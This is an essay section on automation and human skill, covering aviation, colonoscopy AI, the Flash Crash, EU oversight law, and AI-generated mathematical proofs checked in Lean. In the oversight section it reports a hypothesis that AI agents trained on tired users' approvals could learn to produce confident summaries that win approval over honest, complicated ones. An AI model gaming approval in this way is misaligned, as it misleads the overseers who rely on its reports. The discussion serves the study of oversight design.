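| 0 seconds | The copilot at the controls takes over and raises the nose |
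| 11 seconds | The other copilot says that they have lost the speed readings |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning begins to sound and continues for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute | All three speed displays are correct again |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the copilot at the controls mostly kept raising it. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. The aircraft's computers normally prevent a stall, but they had switched to a mode without that protection when the speed readings failed. The BEA thought the copilot might not have fully realised this, and might have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall.

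This fits Bainbridge's account closely. The automation handled the routine flying and handed over control when its sensors failed, in turbulence and at night. Both copilots had practised handling unreliable speed readings in a simulator, but neither had done so at high altitude, where a small mistake can cause a stall. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. The BEA concluded that existing training did not make up for the lack of manual flying at high altitude. The copilots had therefore probably never learned the skill they needed, rather than learned it and lost it.

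Poor design also contributed. The crew got no message that the speed readings disagreed. The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the wing's angle as unknown. When the copilot lowered the nose, the speed reading recovered and the warning started again, so the right action set off the alarm. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose. More practice at flying by hand might not have overcome such a misleading signal.

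An investigation like this can establish the order of events and rule out some explanations. The recorders showed, for example, that the engines worked normally and always responded to the crew. But one accident cannot show how often pilots fail to take over successfully. Other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise before 2009, and the BEA found that they too had repeatedly failed to apply the official procedure. None of those known cases had led to a serious departure from the flight path. The lack of training therefore made a crash more likely but not inevitable, and the size of its effect cannot be estimated from this report.

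### What airline pilots can still do by hand

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 active Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation.

The pilots could still control the aircraft well, although only two said they ever practised with all the automatic aids off. They did much worse at keeping track of where they were and what to do next. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after aborting the landing.

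The researchers also gave the pilots false speed readings, much like those on Air France 447. Fifteen of the 16 flew close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and half set it off at least four times. But 14 lowered the nose at the first warning, as they should have, and 15 eventually worked out what was wrong. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, perhaps because their training covered only a few familiar failures.

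Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for about 30% of the differences in errors between pilots. The researchers suggest that pilots keep these mental skills by following what the automation is doing instead of letting their attention drift.

This explanation is plausible, but the study could not test it directly. The researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group of pilots who flew less automated aircraft, so some of the pilots may never have been good at these tasks. The test was also harder than a real flight in one respect, because the researchers told the copilot not to point out mistakes.

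### What automation has done for air safety

Flying has become far safer as aircraft have become more automated. Around 1970, a passenger boarding an airliner had roughly a one in 350,000 chance of dying on the flight. By around 2020, the chance was about one in 13.7 million, almost 40 times lower.

Automation is not the only cause of this, since engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and crew training also improved. But systems that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground have clearly made a once common type of accident rare. Pilots also lose control less often in newer airliners, whose computers stop them from stalling or overstressing the aircraft. That comparison is imperfect because newer aircraft tend to belong to richer airlines with better maintenance.

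Accident reports give a biased picture of automation because investigators write hundreds of pages about a crash that follows an autopilot failure, but nobody investigates the crashes that autopilots prevent. The Air France 447 crash is a good reason to train pilots better, but not to remove autopilots.

Airlines can use automation and still have pilots practise flying by hand. The BEA recommended compulsory, regular exercises in recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude. Since 2019, the United States has required airline pilots to practise recovering from full stalls in simulators. Airlines can afford this training partly because the law requires it of them all, so none gains an advantage by skipping it. A profession without such a rule may find practice harder to pay for.

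### Colonoscopy in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera passes them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors who regularly used such a system became worse at finding adenomas without it.

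Researchers studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients. The plausible range for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

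The study became the best-known evidence that AI can deskill professionals, but AI may not have been the only change during it. Poland suspended its national bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the doctors may have been more rushed. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, and did not know why more than a third of the patients had a colonoscopy.

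Adenoma detection was lower than expected both with and without AI. A pooled analysis of 20 trials found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points, so doctors who began at 28.4% might have been expected to reach about 36% with it. They found adenomas in only 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI. Deskilling could explain both results if it also made doctors less effective when they used AI, but so could a change in patients or workload.

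A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these explanations because it has no group that went through the same months without the new technology. If the rate at similar clinics without AI had fallen from 28% to 24% over the same winter, 4 of the 6 points would probably have nothing to do with AI. If it had stayed at 28%, the case for deskilling would be much stronger.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience and had used AI for only a few months, and only on some days. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less focused and felt less responsible when the AI was off. Such a change would still harm patients, but a hospital might be able to reverse it more quickly than a loss of skill. The harm is uncertain, though, since the doctors found about as many advanced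 adenomas per colonoscopy as before.

### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian study did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both this study and the Polish one.

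| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The figures show how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear change between the first and last phases in either group, so the doctors seemed neither to have lost skill nor to have learned from the AI.

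The Norwegian result is reassuring but does not refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, it is compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. The Norwegian researchers counted only larger polyps, so they would have missed a decline in finding small ones. The inexperienced doctors had about two years to improve with ordinary practice, which could have hidden some harm from AI. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

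Other studies are more positive. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls research by Okumura and colleagues a "reassuring signal". *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. Together, the colonoscopy studies do not establish that AI deskills experienced doctors, but they make the possibility worth testing in a randomised trial, which Budzyń and colleagues also call for.

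### The Flash Crash

In aviation and medicine, a person was at least in a position to act. On 6 May 2010, trading programs in the United States interacted so quickly that people could do little until the worst was over. The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, recovered most of the loss within minutes, and ended the day down 348 points (MarketWatch, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash*, 2010).

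The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the two American market regulators, traced the crash to a single large order. Prices were already falling because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m., an investment company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future value of the American stock market. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

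The rule was meant to prevent the sale from swamping the market. If other traders exchanged 100,000 contracts in a minute, the program would offer about 9,000 in the next. If trading doubled, it would offer 18,000, on the assumption that a busier market could absorb more.

That assumption failed because of how other programs behaved. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first but did not want to hold them for long, so they began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This raised the volume without adding any real buyers, and the selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

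As prices fell, many firms' trading systems paused automatically so that people could decide what to do. Some of them decided to stop trading. This was sensible for each firm, but it left even fewer buyers, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. E-mini contracts stopped falling after an automatic system at the Chicago exchange paused trading in them for five seconds. Buyers then returned and prices recovered.

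The regulators published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). The crash had lasted about half an hour, but their final report did not come out until 30 September, almost five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The report's explanation was still incomplete. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, but researchers still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

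People could understand the selling program, whose rule fits in one sentence, but they had not foreseen how it would interact with the other programs. Testing each program on its own would probably not have revealed the danger. This limit of individual testing matters for AI agents that trade, negotiate or write software together.

The crash also shows that people can make a fast system safer without understanding everything it does. Soon afterwards, regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares, which give people time to think whatever the cause of a price fall. This works because markets can stop for five minutes with little harm, which an aircraft in flight can't do. Bainbridge similarly singled out failures that leave only seconds to act. She argued that the response to these must be automatic, and that if engineers can't make it reliable, they should not build a plant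 whose failure would be unacceptable.

### What European law asks of human overseers

Many rules on AI still depend on a "human in the loop", a person who supervises the machine and can step in. The best-known is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems the law calls high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

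- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or ignore, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

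These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses, and a year later to AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 on new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Article 14 describes good oversight well, and it is unusual in naming automation bias. But people who are aware of a bias may still fail to resist it. Radiologists know that computers make mistakes, yet the least experienced ones in the mammogram experiment missed most of the AI's errors. The article also sets no minimum for how many of a system's errors an overseer should catch.

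### Whether people can do the job the rules give them

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, compared 41 such policies from around the world with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people often cannot perform the oversight the policies require. They struggle to judge how good an algorithm's advice is, and when they override it, they often make the decision worse.

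Green thinks such policies can do more harm than having none. A government may adopt a faulty algorithm because a human will supposedly catch its mistakes. When the algorithm fails, the government can blame the official overseeing it instead of those who chose to buy it. He would require the government to show that using an algorithm was appropriate at all, and that research supported the form of oversight it planned. The public could review this evidence before the system went into use.

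Some human checks clearly work, although this evidence is a strong argument against assuming that oversight does. A doctor can order a biopsy before treating a suspected cancer, and two pilots often catch each other's mistakes. In both cases, the people checking have time, relevant skill and evidence that does not come from the machine. Many official reviews lack these conditions, and an official who sees only a risk score and has five minutes per case has none of them.

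AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction, make such conditions harder to meet. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. Users get tired and approve requests without looking closely. They also do less of the underlying work, so they gradually become less able to judge it.

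The agents could then get better at winning approval rather than at doing the work, because developers often train AI on signs of human approval. If tired users approve a confident summary more readily than a complicated but honest one, training on those approvals will reward confident summaries, which make careful checking less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, not as something they have observed.

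Mitchell and colleagues also have little direct evidence that overseeing agents wears down skill. They cite research on older kinds of automation, programmers' accounts of their own boredom and the MIT study of brain activity during essay writing, which is weak evidence of lasting harm. Some users may adapt, as people learned to be wary of search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user must authorise as they happen. This difference is real and makes supervision harder, but it doesn't prove that supervision erodes skill.

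### Making oversight work

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the design of agents and the way organisations use them:

| Problem | Proposed remedy | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's answer sways the overseer | Overseers record their own view before they see it | This takes some of the time the agent was meant to save |
| Constant requests for approval tire people | The agent asks only about important actions and groups related changes together | Someone has to predict which actions will matter |
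| People approve without checking | The organisation plants known errors and sees whether they catch them | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Skills fade | Overseers regularly do the work without AI | The organisation gets less done on those days |
| The overseer benefits from saying yes | Someone with no stake in the result does the review, and the organisation rewards careful checking | It needs more people with the right skills |

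Several of these ideas are close to Bainbridge's. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. But she opposed making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors could have the same effect unless the organisation tells people afterwards which errors were planted. Airports already do this with security staff, whose X-ray screens sometimes show an image of a weapon that is not in the bag.

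Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the results to judge performance. People may then learn to pass the test instead of doing the job. Users tend to dislike designs that make them think harder, so a company that adopts such designs may lose customers to one that does not. Nobody has yet tested the whole set of remedies on people who supervise agents.

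Planted errors could still supply some of the evidence Green wants governments to provide. A reviewer who misses half of all errors has only a 3% chance of catching five planted ones in a row, so even a short test can expose very poor oversight. Showing that oversight is good takes a longer test. A reviewer who misses one error in ten would still catch all five 59% of the time, and an agency would need to plant about 29 before such a reviewer had less than a 5% chance of catching them all. The agency would also have to know the right answer in every test, which becomes harder once the machine does work that no person can do.

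## Mathematics and science: results that are proved but not understood

Someone has to know the right answers to test a reviewer with planted errors. Mathematics can avoid this requirement because a computer can certify that a proof is correct even if no person can follow it. This makes mathematics the clearest case for asking what people still lack when they rely on a machine they know is right. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, passed independent checks before anyone could explain it from beginning to end.

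### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians first argued about this in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours.

Their proof supposes that some maps need five colours and considers the one with the fewest countries. If that map had a country with only three neighbours, you could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour its neighbours do not use. Four colours would then be enough, so the map cannot contain such a country. Mathematicians call an arrangement "reducible" if they can rule it out this way.

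Every map has a country with five or fewer neighbours, so it would be enough to show that each of these cases is reducible. Alfred Kempe thought he had done this in 1879, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found a mistake in the case of five neighbours. Appel and Haken replaced that case with nearly 2,000 larger arrangements. They showed, mostly by hand, that the map must contain at least one of them, and a computer spent more than 1,000 hours checking that each was reducible.

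The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) whether the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was a proof in the old sense. Mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, which means checking each step. Nobody had checked the computer's part this way, so belief in the theorem rested partly on a kind of experiment, in which a machine ran a program and gave certain answers. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius named Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. People have better evidence that computers are reliable than the Martians have for Simon, but he thought accepting the theorem still meant changing the idea of proof.

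Doubts about the theorem's correctness have since faded. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that a proof checker verified in full. Heidari and Mohseni add that mathematicians accepted the original proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program.

### What Thurston wanted from a proof

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, attributed the controversy to a desire to understand why the theorem is true. He thought it had little to do with correctness, as he wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). Collas (2026) recounts in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding, rather than how they prove theorems.

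A calculator can confirm that 111,111,111 squared is 12,345,678,987,654,321 without showing why. Long multiplication shows the reason. It stacks nine copies of the number, each shifted one place, so the columns contain one 1, then two, and so on up to nine and back down. Someone who sees this also knows that the pattern will break with ten 1s, because the middle column will add up to ten and carry a digit, while someone who has only the calculator's answer has no reason to expect the break.

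Early in his career, Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the field. He thought there was still work to do, but that his papers had made it hard for newcomers to learn how he was thinking and had left them unsure what they could contribute. He later put more effort into teaching people his methods. His experience suggests that even correct proofs by a human can discourage people from working in a field if few can build on them.

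### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing and checking proofs. A person or an AI writes a statement and its proof in Lean, and the software breaks the proof into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against fixed rules of logic, so nobody has to read the proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier 2026) explains that if the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, no matter how the proof was found.

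Proofs written in Lean can draw on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

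Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, lists three things people still have to check: that Lean accepts the proofs, that nobody has added extra axioms, and that the formal statements mean what the author says they mean. Software can do most of the checking for the first two, but the third needs human judgment. For example, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. An author who forgets this may state a different theorem from the one intended, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

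A formal proof can also differ from the paper released with it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a result about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that OpenAI's Lean proof did not correspond to its written proof, as Leo Torres reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean check therefore supports the theorem, but it does not show that the explanation people can read is correct.

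In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp and use. The two used to go together because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without some of the ideas behind it. AI can now produce a logical proof that is not intelligible. Conversely, people can follow an argument that turns out to be wrong. On the day the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, of a more general version. About eight hours later, Vakil reported that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

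### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. A typical result took about three hours of computing, and 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

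The most important result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on the line of complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from a standard estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the error is at most roughly x^(1/2).

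OpenAI's model proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8 and limits the error to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, ignoring smaller factors, this allows an error of about 100 trillion, compared with about 100 million under the full hypothesis. Even so, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a human who proved the weaker version would have earned "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026).

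Number theorists soon worked out how the 199-page proof works. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof introduces no new concepts but reveals hidden connections between old ones. Two of the people studying it, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, had invented some of its techniques, which probably helped them understand it faster.

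### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no comments. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Claude's attempts at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge decided not to share.

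The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

- The statement is the one that already existed in Mathlib, which experts had examined.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

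Mathematicians could therefore be confident in the theorem within about a day, but understanding it is taking longer. Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered large parts of the mathematics. He could describe the starting point, a method already used to prove a version of the hypothesis for a simpler kind of number system, and he credited Claude with the decisive idea for adapting it. But Maier reported that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument.

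*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a good measure of early progress. Rubinstein had written this 265-page guide by 22 November with the help of several AI models. It shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader could follow the top level of the argument but still had to rely on Lean for much of the rest.

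Three days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. They also made a more readable version of 300,000 lines. At five seconds a line and eight hours a day, reading the original would take about eight years, and reading the 300,000-line version would take 52 days. An expert could attempt that, though finishing would not guarantee understanding.

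Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compared the Riemann proof with two others that Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and colleagues had produced with heavy use of AI. Those two showed that a fluid's motion can become infinitely extreme even if nothing pushes the fluid from outside. Tao considered the proof for fluids without friction the best "digested" of the three, since people could read it. He ranked the proof for fluids with friction second, because its strategy was broadly clear but the paper needed more work, and the Riemann proof last.

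### Matrix multiplication and 3SUM

Matrices are grids of numbers that computers multiply constantly in graphics, physics and AI. The school method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the best possible value to be 2. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI found that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. Doubling the size of very large matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method.

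OpenAI published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it again. On 24 November the company added a proof that no method can do better, and formalised the exponent in Lean. People have reconstructed the October result, so they probably understand it better than the November proof. The November proof may matter more for understanding, because it should explain why the expected answer of 2 was wrong.

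OpenAI's November release also settled what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One result is a new kind of efficient algorithm for linear programming, a method for making the best use of limited resources. The other disproves a conjecture about short paths between the corners of many-dimensional shapes, and its proof passed Lean's check.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published on 5 October, may contain the proof that people can best explain. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and many other results in computer science relied on the assumption that no method could do substantially better. An internal Anthropic model disproved this assumption and a similar one about finding the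 shortest routes through a network. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the proof.

They lowered the 3SUM exponent only slightly, from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, this would save about 1% of the steps, even if the new method added no overhead. The result is valuable almost entirely for what people can learn from it about computation, so it would have been worth much less if nobody had understood it.

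| Result (2026) | How far people could explain the proof by late November |
|---|---|
| 3SUM and shortest routes | Two experts had simplified and strengthened it |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Number theorists had unpacked it and recognised its methods |
| Matrix multiplication, faster method | Outside researchers had proved it again |
| Matrix multiplication, proof that nothing is faster | Newly released, with the exponent formalised in Lean |
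| Riemann hypothesis | People knew the starting idea and part of the outline, but nobody could explain the whole |

All of these results came from AI, so using AI does not by itself determine whether people will understand a proof. Understanding depends more on how long the proof is, whether it uses familiar methods, and whether experts spend time rewriting it. Mathematicians and AI companies can choose to have experts do this rewriting.

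### How mathematicians responded

On 11 September, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major open problems but objected to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark. They argued that solving problems is only a tool for reaching conceptual understanding and a rough measure of it. According to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), an article by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), they worried that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also complained that companies rush out solutions without extracting the new ideas or crediting earlier work. They were concerned, too, about students, who develop research skills by working on problems.

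Tao (2026) had described one way this could happen in a post about the Navier-Stokes equations eight days earlier. He warned that a mainly AI-generated solution might appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". A famous problem attracts people who invent new methods while trying to solve it. Once somebody announces the answer, people have less reason to try, even if the answer comes without useful methods. Something similar happened to Thurston's field. But this outcome is not inevitable, since by November Tao could already see the general strategy of one AI-assisted Navier-Stokes proof.

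The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) had proposed standards in June. It argues that credit and responsibility should belong to humans, and that mathematical organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments in AI proofs. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, told the University of Edinburgh that he thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI and mostly avoids reading AI-written text.

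STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires each paper to come with a video in which an author explains the work. The program committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each can submit at most five papers, which the conference makes public under their names. Despite these rules, the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 at each of the two previous conferences.

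A video is a weak test, because an author can rehearse an explanation that AI wrote. Live questions would reveal more, though few conferences could arrange them for 1,665 papers. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) suggests rewarding "motivated explanations" of mathematics much as the profession has rewarded new proofs. This could help with the Riemann proof, since making it intelligible would be difficult and useful work but would not prove anything new.

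### Whether results matter more than understanding

People who use a theorem usually need to know only that it is true. Mathematicians have published thousands of results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and these became theorems as soon as the proof was secure, with no need to wait for an explanation. Engineers also use mathematics they could not prove, and they and their customers benefit if AI can give them more of it.

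In a reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that ideas about understanding have changed before. For example, the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, took many authors decades and thousands of pages. Mathematicians accept it even though it may be more than any one of them can fully absorb. He expects that it may take a "village" of mathematicians to interpret what AI produces.

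The comparison supports relying on mathematics that people understand collectively, but not on mathematics that no one understands. Each part of the classification was written by a person who could explain it to others. When Alpöge released his proof, many of its parts had no human author who could explain them. Nguyen could reply that the mathematical community will catch up, and the rapid shortening of the Riemann proof makes this more plausible.

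However, catching up with one proof is easier than catching up with all of them. Suppose AI proves 300 important theorems a month and mathematicians can understand 100. After a year, they will have a backlog of 2,400. Better AI explanations could help them understand more, if people can learn from those explanations. Otherwise, mathematicians will have to choose which proofs are worth understanding.

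Results in pure mathematics often have little practical benefit to offset the loss of understanding. Leech and colleagues note that the quasi-Riemann hypothesis lets some algorithms work without random choices, but the versions that use random choices are already fast. Tao observes that settling the Navier-Stokes problem would not transform weather forecasts. The public would therefore have lost almost nothing if mathematicians had spent an extra year on the ideas. The case for putting results first is much stronger in medicine.

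### Control without understanding in science

James Evans and Eamon Duede extend the problem from mathematics to nature in *After Science* (2025). According to Heidari and Mohseni's summary, Evans and Duede observe that AI lets people control nature faster than they come to understand it. A laboratory might use AI to find a material or drug that works and never learn why.

Scientists cannot check an empirical finding as rigorously as Lean checks a proof. A clinical trial shows that a drug helped certain patients under certain conditions, while a proof covers every case in its statement. An explanation therefore has more practical value in science than in mathematics, because it helps people predict when a treatment will stop working.

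The history of scurvy shows how risky it can be to rely on a cure without understanding it. The British navy began issuing lemon juice to its sailors in 1795, and the disease almost disappeared from its ships. Nobody knew that vitamin C was responsible, and in the nineteenth century the navy switched to lime juice, which contained much less of it. Faster ships and fresh food hid the mistake until an Arctic expedition in 1875 suffered a serious outbreak. Doctors then doubted the old cure, and some blamed tainted meat. The navy had been right to use lemons before anyone knew why they worked, but without that knowledge it could not tell which changes would make the treatment fail.

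### A test for delegation, and labels for findings

Under Heidari and Mohseni's test, scientists can delegate research to AI only if they can still understand the results and people still direct the work. Whether a task meets the first condition depends on where the understanding comes from. A mathematician who wrote a proof can let Lean check it, because the mathematician already understands it. If AI wrote the proof too, a successful check shows only that the result is correct. A researcher who reviews published studies can let AI find them, because the insight comes from comparing them. But an anthropologist cannot have AI talk to the people being studied without changing the research.

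Rules about how people use AI in private would be hard to enforce. Heidari and Mohseni would therefore test understanding where universities and journals already test it, such as in examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers. They care less about whether someone used AI than about whether that person can defend the work without it.

One proposal would call a finding "verified" if people have checked it by methods their field accepts, and "understood" if members of the field can also explain, defend and contest it. A paper would state which label applies to an AI-found result and whether its own argument relies on a finding that nobody understands. Funders would pay for research that turns verified findings into understood ones, giving priority to findings that many others depend on.

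For decades, mathematicians did something similar by writing "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" at the start of theorems that relied on it. They can now drop the assumption, but under this proposal they would add that the theorem relies on a proof people do not yet fully understand. This one-sentence note would show which parts of the proof most need explaining.

The labels would be less precise than they sound. Experts might understand the outline of a proof but not its core, as with Rubinstein's guide, so a field would need a way to record partial understanding. Labels would also help little with the second part of the test. Leech and colleagues compared OpenAI's October results with an AI-ranked list of the "top 500" open problems. If researchers come to rely on such lists, machines will influence which questions people consider important, even if people understand every answer.

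### Whether insisting on understanding costs lives

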